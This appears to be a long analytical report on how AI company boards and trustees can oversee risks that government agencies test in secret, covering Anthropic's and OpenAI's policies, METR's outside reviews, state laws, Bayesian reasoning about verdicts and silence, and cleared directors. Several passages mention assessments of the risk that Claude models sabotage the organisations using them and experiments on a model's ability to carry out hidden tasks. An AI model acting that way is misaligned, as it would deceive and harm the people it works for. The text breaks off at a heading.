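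The United Kingdom relies more on administrative policy and less on categories written into law. Its government classifies information as Official, Secret or Top Secret, vets individuals, and clears company sites for sensitive work. It has no general equivalent of Restricted Data, although separate laws restrict the disclosure of certain information about atomic energy plants, nuclear security and uranium enrichment. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, a government contractor may disclose protected information with official authorisation, or for the purposes of the contract if no official restriction forbids it. A British director would therefore face much the same obstacle as an American one, but the maximum prison sentence under the Act is two years.

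## What do AI companies' own rules let their overseers see?

Anthropic's rules entitle its directors and trustees to every Risk Report, the company's periodic assessment of catastrophic risk. The trustees are also entitled to regular briefings. OpenAI's rules let a board committee demand information from executives. But no company policy can override federal secrecy law, so these rights don't extend to classified test results. Anthropic's Risk Reports also have no section on nuclear weapons or cyberattacks, the two dangers for which the US government is known to run secret tests.

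### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and appears to be the latest version. It commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's own experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead with developing or releasing models. They then "promptly" send the report, the colleagues' feedback and their own decisions to the board and the LTBT.

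The overseers therefore usually hear about a decision after executives have made it. But if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve the report. The policy gives the trustees something like a veto only in this case.

Different readers get different versions:

| Reader | Version | What Anthropic may leave out |
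|---|---|---|
| Board and LTBT | The report, internal feedback and the executives' decisions | No grounds stated |
| At least 200 employees | The final report, unredacted | Nothing |
| All "regular-clearance" employees | A minimally redacted report | As little as possible |
| Outside reviewers | A private copy | Only what legal prohibitions or the protection of its legal rights require |
| The public | A redacted report | Material covered by legal duties, intellectual property, public safety or privacy, among other reasons |

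Regular-clearance employees have Anthropic's ordinary level of internal access, which is unrelated to government security clearance. Anthropic's security plans from October 2024 described "multiple clearance levels" within the company for protecting such things as its training techniques. An engineer with the highest company clearance may have no government clearance.

Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly on matters related to the Risk Reports, including model training, capability tests and safeguards. The trust can ask for an outside review of all or part of a report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. Version 3.2 of the policy, which took effect on 29 April, added these three provisions (Anthropic, 2026). The trust also receives Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for reducing risk, and the board approves changes to the policy in consultation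 with the trust.

### Why a classified finding would probably leave no trace

For the public version, Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to give a brief reason. Its listed reasons include compliance with "national security restrictions". Even so, a trustee probably wouldn't see a redaction where a classified finding had been left out. This is an inference from the policy's terms, since Anthropic hasn't explained how it would handle such a finding.

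At least 200 Anthropic employees have to receive the unredacted report. If it contained even one classified sentence, all of them would need a security clearance and a need to know, and Anthropic would have to keep the document on approved systems. Federal rules also require companies to clear as few people as possible. The report would therefore almost certainly omit a classified finding from the start. Anthropic would then have nothing to redact and could disclose every redaction in the report without hinting that the finding existed.

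The reference to national security restrictions probably matters more for controlled but unclassified information, such as the NNSA's list of nuclear risk indicators. If a Risk Report quoted from the list, Anthropic would have to remove the passage before publication and disclose the removal. A trustee could ask to see the passage, and the NNSA could agree without requiring a background check.

Anthropic could close part of the gap by stating in the report when something has been left out for legal reasons. The policy doesn't require this, and the government would also have to agree, because it can classify the fact that a finding exists.

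Until July, the policy required Anthropic to show the unredacted report to all regular-clearance staff. Anthropic explained in its notes on the change that some information might be important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The smaller readership is probably good for the trustees, since the report can now include more of the company's own secrets. But 200 readers are still far too many for a classified result.

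The policy also relies on employees to notice if the public version is misleading. This is a sensible check on ordinary redactions, because hundreds of people can compare the two versions. But only the few employees who knew of a classified finding could notice a problem with how it was handled, and they couldn't explain it to their colleagues. Anthropic has a channel for reporting breaches of the policy, and the board gets quarterly updates on all reports, substantiated or not, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. However, obeying secrecy law is hardly a breach, and an employee couldn't describe the finding in an ordinary complaint.

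### What the Risk Reports cover

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, assesses four categories of catastrophic risk:

- **Sabotage by AI models** inside important organisations: very low but not negligible
- **Automated research** in key fields: very low
- **Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons**: very low but not negligible
- **New kinds of chemical and biological weapons**: low, with substantial uncertainty

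An appendix explains how Anthropic chooses its categories. The company prefers to study a few risks closely rather than many superficially. It considers how much damage a threat could do, how likely that damage is, whether AI clearly adds to the danger, and whether the scenario is plausible given history. It also gives some weight to how hard it would be to get early warning.

The appendix doesn't mention nuclear weapons, so readers can only infer why. A nuclear attack meets the test of potential damage. Anthropic may have decided that AI adds little because small groups can't get the material, or that the scenario is less plausible because no terrorist group has ever set off a nuclear weapon. Both reasons are weaker for state programmes. Pakistan, for example, built its weapons partly with designs taken from a European enrichment company.

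Anthropic's August report is similar. It covers misaligned AI systems, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons, according to Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). Mowshowitz calls it "odd" that the core categories leave out cyber risks, but accepts that there is an argument that cyberattacks aren't catastrophic enough on their own. Anthropic tests its models' cyber abilities and publishes results in system cards, so trustees can learn something about them. But the Risk Report is the document the policy requires executives to send them.

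This omission weakens most of the trust's rights under the policy, because those rights are tied to the Risk Reports. The trust receives the reports, gets briefings on related matters, and can request reviews of the reports. A trustee could read an unredacted report, commission an outside review of it, and still learn nothing about whether Claude can help build a nuclear weapon. The trustees could, however, argue for a nuclear section when Anthropic next consults them on changes to the policy.

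The policy's automatic trigger for outside review has the same limitation. Anthropic must commission a full review if a report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A model that gave expert advice on nuclear weapon design but was mediocre at AI research wouldn't trigger the review.

Anthropic still covers nuclear risk in another document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published for a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026. The framework describes how the company assesses and reduces nuclear, radiological and cyber threats, among others. The Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't commit the company to giving the trustees any assessments made under that framework. Trustees who want to know about nuclear risk should ask for those assessments, since management can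 share any unclassified part.

Anthropic's lobbying suggests that nuclear risk has become less of a priority for the company. The federal transparency rules it proposed in 2025 would have explicitly required developers to address nuclear harms. Its June 2026 proposal gave priority to biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research.

### How outside review has worked

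Most experience with outside review of these reports comes from METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic has shown it a good deal of private material. In an October 2025 pilot, METR (2025) found that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance.

The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), dealt with the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the organisations using it. The reviewers read an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report and judged each of its five redactions. Anthropic had attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR thought that revealing the passages would have harmed Anthropic without helping the public much, although it considered part of one passage harmless to publish. It also noted that one of the four passages redacted as intellectual property contained none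 and was only commercially sensitive. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

Information that had never been in the report mattered more. Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions, which led METR to withdraw one objection and soften others. In those answers, Anthropic also disclosed that an automated scan of its training environments had failed for 4% of them, and that some experiments on the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks had methodological flaws.

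METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included this private information in the report. Its check on secrecy covered only the redacted passages, so it couldn't have caught a classified finding left out of the report from the start.

A second review in 2026 shows how much an outsider with access can add. Anthropic's case in its February Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. METR asked about the details for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Five employees had at first given more worrying answers, and Anthropic had followed up with them. Anthropic revealed only in correspondence that one of the five never directly answered the question. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo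 (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged that the report's evidence didn't show this. It based its own conclusion on its tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of science. An overseer of a nuclear assessment couldn't easily find similar evidence, because the public is unlikely to hear about a weapons programme that a model has helped.

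The review was also slow. METR received the private material on 6 March and published the result nine weeks later, on 8 May (METR, 2026). By then Anthropic had a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Under its current policy, Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days.

METR had also signed a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review or veto it altogether. Anthropic did neither, but METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes. The July policy gives reviewers more freedom to publish. They can share their concerns about Anthropic publicly as long as they leave out confidential information, which includes "matters of national security".

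A reviewer other than METR would probably have to handle nuclear or cyber findings. METR wrote that it lacked expertise in these fields when it explained why it hadn't looked deeply into whether AI research is a good early warning sign for other kinds of research. Anthropic can divide a Risk Report among several reviewers, so it could add a nuclear specialist if the report had a nuclear section.

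METR has tried a more independent arrangement with several companies at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored those models. No company could veto the report, but each could remove its own private information from it. METR disclosed a removal only if it thought the information was highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the project at any point without METR disclosing it, so readers can't know whether a fifth company started and then withdrew.

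METR acknowledged these weaknesses and its need to stay on good terms with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It considers the project a step forward and wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose. That seems a fair assessment of a pilot, but a board shouldn't treat such a report as an audit.

The trust has been able to request an outside review since April but had not requested one for the August report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats such a review as one of three things that would help settle doubts about the report. Another is the details of an incident that Anthropic redacted from the public version. Anthropic had asked Claude to review the report, and Claude could read about the incident, as the trustees presumably could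 too.

The trustees may have been satisfied with what they read and with their briefings. thezvi thinks they should at least request a review next time. This seems right, because a request would take the trust little effort and the August report is 186 pages of difficult technical argument. thezvi also found the report surprisingly candid, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Outside reviewers can check that presumption for information Anthropic itself keeps secret, but not for information the government keeps secret.

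### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards for each major model, and senior executives accept or reject the recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions and can require reports and information from executives, and the board can reverse a decision.

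This right is in one way stronger than the one Anthropic gives its trustees, because the committee doesn't depend on a particular document. The committee can ask about nuclear risk, and may need to, because the 2025 framework puts nuclear and radiological risks in a secondary group of research subjects, outside the main categories with set thresholds.

The committee also appears to use its authority. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has testified about two formal requests for delay.

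Kolter has a separate right to information under an agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general. Kolter sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but not on the operating company's. According to Fortune, the agreement gives Kolter "full observation rights" at the operating company's board meetings and access to the information that board gets about AI safety decisions. This is useful for ordinary matters, but it only lets Kolter see what the directors see, so a classified finding that goes no further than the chief executive would not reach Kolter. If cleared directors meet to discuss such a finding, an agreement with a state official can't entitle Kolter to attend.

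Like Anthropic, OpenAI now has separate documents for its voluntary policy and its legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It still bases its internal decisions on the older, voluntary Preparedness Framework.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, including Google DeepMind and Amazon, which rely more on their own executives. In the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils review and approve the company's response when a model comes close to a dangerous capability. The company also says it aims to inform the government if a model poses a serious, unaddressed risk to the public. Under Amazon's framework from the same month, evaluators are to report a model that crosses a threshold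 to the senior vice president responsible for the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers.

Neither company has an independent body like the LTBT. Their directors can still question management under ordinary company law, but they have to know what to ask. Amazon's framework at least lists nuclear weapons among its main risks, so its evaluators have a reason to look for that risk and a list of people to report it to.

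### State laws on redactions

Williams and Freund observe that company policies of this kind have served as a foundation for state laws. The laws treat secrecy in much the same way. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new frontier model. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a nuclear weapon, if that help could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

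Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with other laws. They must keep the unredacted information for five years and describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, but only as far as that reason permits. A developer withholding something for national security could therefore say very little, and one that had left a classified finding out of its drafts would have no redaction to describe.

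SB 53 also requires companies to report to the state. According to Anthropic's summary, they must give notice of critical safety incidents within 15 days and submit confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. State officials have no automatic right to federal secrets, so a classified result would be missing from these reports too.

The law's whistleblower rules help directors more. A large developer must let employees who work on safety risks report serious dangers anonymously, and must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. An employee who knew a classified result couldn't include it in such a report, but could raise related concerns based on unclassified evidence.

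The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 didn't list national security as a ground for redaction, but it let developers withhold information controlled by state or federal law, which would include classified results. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division were to get a fuller copy, redacted only where federal law required it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amended act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, appears to adopt California's grounds for redaction, including national security.

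A different part of SB 53 may matter more for classified findings. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a chief executive knows from a classified test that a model gives dangerous nuclear advice, and the company publishes a statement that the risk is very low. That statement might break state law, yet federal law would forbid the company to explain why it is wrong. The safest course would be to say nothing about nuclear risk, but an overseer would then have trouble telling whether the company was withholding a classified finding or had stopped studying the risk.

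## What can an uncleared overseer infer from partial disclosures?

An uncleared overseer can infer something from most partial disclosures about a classified test, but usually less than it first appears. The overseer can learn little from a verdict of "no concern" without being able to find out how good the test was. Silence can suggest a bad result, a good one or neither, depending on what the agency or company would have said about a different result. Overseers therefore need to ask how the test was run and reported, and an agency may be able to answer some of those questions even when it can't share the result.

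### From the fact of a test to the company's decision

The least an agency or company can disclose is that a test took place. This shows that the agency was interested in the model and had access to it. If the agency tests only the models that worry it, the disclosure is also weak evidence that this one is dangerous, but if it tests every frontier model, an overseer learns nothing about the danger.

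People may also read too much into the fact that a test took place. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) warns that if outside evaluators work inside an AI company and publish only that a review occurred, this could create a false sense of security, because readers might take the company's participation as evidence that its practices are adequate. Under one kind of contract the paper describes, the company could block publication of the findings but would still have to disclose the review's purpose and dates. A reader who saw only those details couldn't tell whether the company had blocked a report or nobody had planned one.

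The test date and model name are a little more useful, since an overseer can use them to check whether the test came before the release and whether the company still sells that model. Axios gave roughly this much detail about the NNSA's pilot. But two models can share a name. Axios described the Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the pilot as the model Anthropic unveiled in June 2024, and Anthropic had released an upgraded model under the same name before the article appeared in November.

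In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They ask developers to state exactly which model versions they tested and whether any was identical to the released one, because earlier versions are often less capable.

An overseer who sees only a verdict, such as "concern" or "no concern", can infer which side of a threshold the model fell on, but not where the threshold was or how close the model came to it. The verdict may also not show whether the testers had a state weapons programme or an amateur in mind.

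A sanitised summary can include reasons as well as a verdict, but its writers choose which doubts to keep. In October 2002, a week before Congress was due to vote on using force against Iraq, the CIA released an unclassified version of a secret intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compares the two versions. The public version dropped the words "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings, so its opinions read as facts. It left out a box of confidence levels, so readers didn't learn that the agencies had low confidence in their ability to predict when Saddam Hussein would use such weapons. It also omitted dissents from the Energy Department, the Air Force and the State Department's intelligence bureau.

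A Senate committee later concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. Most of the changes made the threat look more serious or more certain, but some omissions arguably had the opposite effect. A trustee reading a summary of a nuclear test therefore shouldn't assume that the errors are all in the same direction. The missing Energy Department dissent is especially relevant because the NNSA is part of that department. If its specialists disagreed about a model, a summary could omit the disagreement and still be accurate in every sentence.

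A safeguard built from the findings, such as the nuclear classifier that Anthropic developed with the NNSA, shows what kind of misuse the testers thought worth catching. People without clearances can also test whether it works. But a company might build a safeguard because the current model is dangerous or because it expects a later one to be. An overseer can't infer from the safeguard alone that the current model is dangerous, or that the company has dealt with the danger.

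An overseer can learn the most from the company's decision about the model, if the people who made that decision knew the result. If a chief executive delays a profitable release after seeing a classified finding, the delay is good evidence that the finding was serious, because it is expensive. Going ahead with the release is weaker evidence of safety, since the company makes money from it. The executives may have received only high-level metrics, as Anthropic did from the NNSA. Companies also delay products for many ordinary reasons, so an overseer should ask whether the release was already behind schedule.

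### How much is a verdict worth?

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that before a test, an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model poses a serious danger. The test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, the results would be:

| | "Concern" | "No concern" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 80 | 20 | 100 |
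| Safe models | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

If the verdict is "no concern", the model is one of the 830 in the second column, of which 20 are dangerous, so the chance of serious danger falls from 10% to about 2.4%. If the verdict is "concern", the chance rises to 80 in 170, or about 47%. The model is still slightly more likely to be safe than dangerous, but few boards would want to release it at those odds.

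More generally, let p be the chance of danger before the test, s the share of dangerous models the test catches, and f the share of safe models it wrongly flags. The chance of danger after "no concern" is then:

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

An uncleared overseer usually doesn't know s. Changing only that number gives:

| Share of dangerous models caught | Chance of danger after "no concern" | Chance of danger after "concern" |
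|---|---|---|
| 30% | about 8% | 25% |
| 80% | about 2.4% | about 47% |
| 95% | about 0.6% | about 51% |

A "no concern" verdict barely changes the overseer's view if it comes from the poor test, but removes most of the worry if it comes from the very good one. Someone who hears only the verdict can't tell which test produced it, though the remaining risk is about 13 times as high with the poor test. An overseer who thinks the two tests are equally likely should estimate the remaining risk at about 4.4%.

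The remaining risk also depends on the estimate before the test. If that estimate is 30% for a much more capable model, a "no concern" verdict from the 80% test leaves a risk of about 8.7%. A board therefore shouldn't expect the same verdict to be as reassuring for each new generation of models.

A hurried or badly equipped test could easily catch as few as 30% of dangerous models. Outsiders can't judge the catch rate of the government's secret cyber tests. People with clearances don't know it exactly either, because measuring it would require a collection of models already known to be dangerous, and no such collection is known to exist. But they can estimate it much better than outsiders can, because they can see the questions, the answers and the grading.

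An agency could make its verdicts more useful without revealing any test questions. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which scores would be strong evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and whether they set those scores before running the test. Failing an easy test is much stronger evidence that a model lacks the capability than failing a very hard one. A trustee would therefore learn far more from "The model failed tasks that a trained student can do" than from "no concern", and an agency might be able to clear the longer statement for release.

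### What does silence mean?

Suppose the agency never reports a "concern" verdict and reports only half of its "no concern" verdicts, chosen at random. The overseer knows that the 80% test took place but hears no verdict. Of the 1,000 models, the agency would stay silent about all 170 with a "concern" verdict and 415 of the others. Those 585 models include 90 dangerous ones (80 that the test caught and 10 that it missed), so the overseer should raise its estimate of the chance of danger from 10% to about 15%.

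The same silence would mean something quite different under another reporting rule:

| What the agency reports | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|
| Nothing, whatever the result | 10% |
| Half of "no concern" results and no "concern" results | about 15% |
| Every "no concern" result and no "concern" results | about 47% |
| Every "concern" result and no "no concern" results | about 2.4% |

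Overseers know which row of the table applies if the agency commits to a reporting rule before the test and tells them what it is. They have to guess when officials or executives decide case by case what to report.

One advantage of a rule of reporting nothing is that nobody should infer anything from the silence. *With a Grain of Salt* (2023) explains that investors likewise learn nothing from a company manager's silence if the manager can't disclose for outside reasons. The halt to CAISI's public reports may be an example, which Hsiao (2026) described in June in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. If the halt covers every leading model, the absence of a CAISI report on the latest Claude model is not evidence that CAISI found something wrong with it.

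Industry practice is closer to deciding case by case. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* sorts information from biological safety tests into three tiers, for the public, trusted networks, and private disclosure. It notes that the tier for several items, including key high-level findings, may depend on the result. This is a reasonable way to avoid publishing hazardous information. But if developers usually publish a certain kind of finding and omit it for one model, a careful reader will wonder whether the finding was bad.

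*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player had private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players tended to disclose favourable information and withhold unfavourable information. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence when they didn't get repeated feedback on their guesses. Trustees are in much the same position with classified results, because they may never find out whether their guess about a past silence was right.

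Silence isn't always a bad sign, even when disclosure is voluntary. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite research finding that restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings didn't disclose them, while those with relatively good ratings disclosed theirs to stand out from worse ones. A company with a strong reputation for safety might similarly see little need to publicise a good result.

A company's competitive position can also affect how often it warns the public about dangerous capabilities. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a company that has found such a capability in its own AI system. A public warning helps defenders prepare, but it may also suggest to a rival that the company has made progress, and the rival may then speed up its research. A company with a valuable lead loses more if that happens, so it warns less often.

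The following numbers are invented to illustrate how this works in Ding's model. Suppose a warning is worth 6 to the company that gives it, and the cost of preparing it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. A rival speeds up after half of all warnings, and when it does, a company with a lead loses 8 and a less advanced company loses 4. The less advanced company expects to lose 2 per warning, so it gives one only if preparing it costs less than 4, which happens 20% of the time. The company with the lead expects to lose 4, so it gives a warning only if preparing it costs less than 2, which happens 10% of the time.

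This result is theoretical, and Ding acknowledges that public records don't show whether Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Claude Mythos Preview changed OpenAI's release schedule. Still, the result gives overseers at the most advanced companies a reason to be wary of silence. It doesn't justify management withholding a company's own findings from trustees, because a confidential briefing wouldn't alert a rival unless it leaked.

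Overseers may not know whether a test took place. If the agency tests only half of all models and otherwise follows the rule in the 15% example, its silence raises the chance that a model is dangerous only to about 12%, because it never tested many of the models it is silent about. Knowing whether a test took place therefore has some value, because it helps the overseer interpret the lack of a verdict.

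A lack of visible action by the company is also weak evidence. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examines 449 reports by governments, academics and independent evaluators, published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identifies 179 findings of significant risk and finds no specific, proportionate public response from the company to 154 of them (86%). Companies may have fixed some of these problems privately, or publicly without crediting the evaluators, and neither would have counted as a response. If companies respond to classified "concern" verdicts at the same 14% rate, and never respond to "no concern", an overseer who sees no public change after the 80% test should lower their estimate of the chance of danger only from 10% to about 9%.

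### Why selective good news deserves a discount

A company can mislead its trustees with true statements if it chooses which results to mention. Suppose three agencies each run a test as good as the one in the first example, with independent errors. The company tells its trustees about one "no concern" verdict, and would have done so whichever test produced it. At least one of the three tests would miss a dangerous model about 49% of the time, while a safe model would almost always get at least one "no concern". The trustees should therefore put the chance of danger at about 5%, roughly double the 2.4% they would get by treating the verdict as the result of a single test. If they knew that all three verdicts were "no concern", the chance would be only about 0.1%.

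Selection can also happen before testing. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect favourable findings. They recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months, which would at least stop a company from publishing only when the results are good. They also want evaluators to keep editorial control and say whether any redactions matter to their conclusions.

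For secret tests, an agency could promise to give the board a verdict on every frontier model the company submits, in the same form and by the same deadline. The board would then know that a missing verdict meant a broken promise or a late test. But the agency couldn't make this promise if it regarded every "concern" verdict as classified. It might then have to withhold the "no concern" verdicts too, because otherwise the board could infer a "concern" verdict whenever it received none.

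Developers also leave out details for reasons that have little to do with security. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with McCaslin and colleagues' standard. Each report lacked details that others gave. If a rival has published the same kind of detail about a similar test, an overseer can reasonably ask management why the company's report omits it.

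### What can an overseer ask about process?

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and arrived at 28 reporting criteria. They wrote them for unclassified tests of chemical and biological knowledge, but many of the criteria concern how people ran the test and used the results, so they suit a secret nuclear or cyber test too. An uncleared overseer could ask:

- **Which version of the model did the testers have?** If it differed from the released one, the overseer should also ask how much less capable it was.
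- **Were the safeguards on or off?** Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that companies should report both kinds of test. Removing safeguards can also make a model perform worse, so a low score without them isn't conclusive.
- **How long did everyone have?** This covers the testers' time with the model and the time people had to consider the results before release. In some past releases, according to McCaslin and colleagues, they had only hours or days.
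- **Who ran the test, and who graded it?** SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, has published some of its pre-release assessments separately from the developer's report, which lets readers compare the two accounts.
- **What was the test for?** ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, asks evaluators to state the intent of a test and the uses it should inform. An overseer should also ask whether the testers decided in advance what would count as a bad result.
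- **Did anyone with a clearance disagree with the conclusion?** A yes or no would help, even without the reasons. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to say explicitly when there were no notable disagreements.
- **Did anything change afterwards?** The company might have added a safeguard, restricted access or delayed the release. If nothing changed, the overseer can ask who decided that nothing needed to.
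- **Would you have told me if the result had been bad?** The answer shows how much weight to give to good news, and management should be able to explain its reporting rule without describing a result.

Some answers to the overseers' questions may be classified, and the company may not know others. Overseers may also draw inferences from when the company stops answering. Suppose a chief executive tells the trustees that cleared staff agreed about four models, then declines to answer about the fifth. The trustees would suspect a disagreement, and the executive might have revealed something classified by refusing. A careful security officer would therefore advise the executive not to start answering. The overseers can avoid this problem by asking the agency, before the next test, which questions it will allow the company to answer for every model, whatever the result.

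## Would giving some overseers security clearances solve the problem?

Giving some overseers security clearances would help, but their uncleared colleagues would still have to vote without knowing the reasons. Even an overseer with a clearance can see a finding only if the agency that holds it agrees that they need to know it. Defence contractors and the US Congress have long relied on a few people to see secrets on behalf of the rest. Experience in Congress suggests those few can learn about a serious problem and still be unable to do much about it.

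### Which overseers have clearances?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have said publicly whether any of its independent overseers currently holds a clearance. Several people around the two companies have had jobs that normally require one. But officials generally lose access to classified information when they leave the government, unless they take on another role that requires it.

| Person | Role at the company | Earlier work | Formal power |
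|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Nakasone | OpenAI director and safety committee member from June 2024 | Head of the NSA | Shares in decisions to delay releases |
| Chris Liddell | Anthropic director | White House deputy chief of staff | Votes on the board |
| Richard Fontaine | LTBT trustee | National Security Council, State Department, Defense Policy Board | Helps elect directors |
| Christopher Stubbs | LTBT trustee | JASON, the defence science group | Helps elect directors |
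| Lisa Gordon-Hagerty | Anthropic advisory council | Head of the NNSA | None |
| David Cohen | Anthropic advisory council | Deputy director of the CIA | None |
| Patrick Shanahan | Anthropic advisory council | Acting Secretary of Defense | None |

OpenAI (2024) presented Nakasone as a leading expert in cybersecurity, and Anthropic emphasised Fontaine's national security experience. C# Corner's *Anthropic Launches National Security Advisory Council* names the three council members. Gordon-Hagerty is probably the best placed of the seven to interpret a nuclear test result, because she ran the NNSA until 2020.

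Paul Christiano, the newest member of OpenAI's safety committee, may have needed a clearance for his work at CAISI, but the OpenAI Foundation didn't mention one when it announced his appointment.

The overseer most likely to have a clearance is also the least independent. Dario Amodei is both a director of Anthropic and its chief executive, and he probably has a clearance because the company does classified work.

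Giving up an oversight role may have made it easier for Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to get a security clearance. Anthropic couldn't have requested one for Cuéllar as a trustee, but it can for an executive whose work requires it.

Some overseers may have clearances even though the companies haven't said so. The Code of Federal Regulations bars a contractor from using its facility clearance for advertising or promotion. People with clearances also have reason to be discreet, because foreign intelligence services look for them.

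### How defence contractors do it

Lockheed Martin, the largest US defence contractor, has a board committee for its classified work. Its *Classified Business and Security Committee Charter* (2026) requires at least three members, all independent directors with suitable clearances. At least one must also sit on the audit committee. The members meet at least twice a year, partly without executives present. They can investigate problems and hire advisers at the company's expense, and they must review, among other things, classified programmes that could cost the company a lot of money.

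The committee reports its actions to the full board, but its reports are "subject at all times to security classification level". The board can revise most of those actions, so uncleared directors could in principle overturn a decision without knowing the reason for it. The committee doesn't see everything either, because some programmes have special access restrictions and the company requests access for members only when their duties require it.

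Two of the four members have military backgrounds. The chair, Heather Wilson, is a former Secretary of the Air Force, according to Fintool's *Heather Wilson*, and John Aquilino is a retired admiral. The other two, John Donovan and Patricia Yarrington, held senior jobs at AT&T and Chevron. A company can therefore choose directors from outside the government if it has time to get them cleared.

Cubic, a smaller contractor, has a looser arrangement. Under the undated charter of its *Classified Business Oversight Committee*, executives may hold up to a third of the seats, and clearances "may be necessary or desirable". An AI company that copied this arrangement could end up with a committee on which the chief executive had access to the classified information but the independent members didn't.

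The government imposes stricter arrangements on foreign-owned contractors. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which supervises contractors' security, describes them in DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*. When a foreign owner controls a company, the board may consist of:

- three outside directors with clearances
- one or two company officers with clearances
- one or two uncleared directors who represent the owner

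The cleared directors make up the company's permanent Government Security Committee and certify compliance every year. The owner's representatives can still take part in ordinary business decisions.

On such a board, the directors with clearances always outnumber those without. An AI company could copy this too. If four of Anthropic's seven directors had the necessary access, they could delay a release without persuading anyone else. But the other three would have little influence over any decision involving a classified finding, including a decision to ignore the finding.

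A voting trust, another arrangement for foreign-owned contractors, resembles Anthropic's LTBT. The foreign owner transfers its shares to three trustees, who join the company's board and have sole power to elect its other directors. The trustees must be resident US citizens, have no earlier ties to the company or its owner, and be eligible for clearances at the company's level. The government therefore already clears independent trustees whose job includes electing directors.

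The government uses a voting trust for a different purpose, though, which is to keep a foreign owner away from secrets, and it approves the trustees. If officials could approve or reject the trustees of Anthropic's trust, that trust would become less independent of the government, which tests Anthropic's models and is in a legal dispute with the company. A less intrusive option might be for an agency to sponsor Anthropic's trust, or the OpenAI Foundation, for a clearance limited to one testing agreement. The industrial security rules allow limited clearances if the agency can show a compelling need.

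### Lockheed's losses on a secret aircraft

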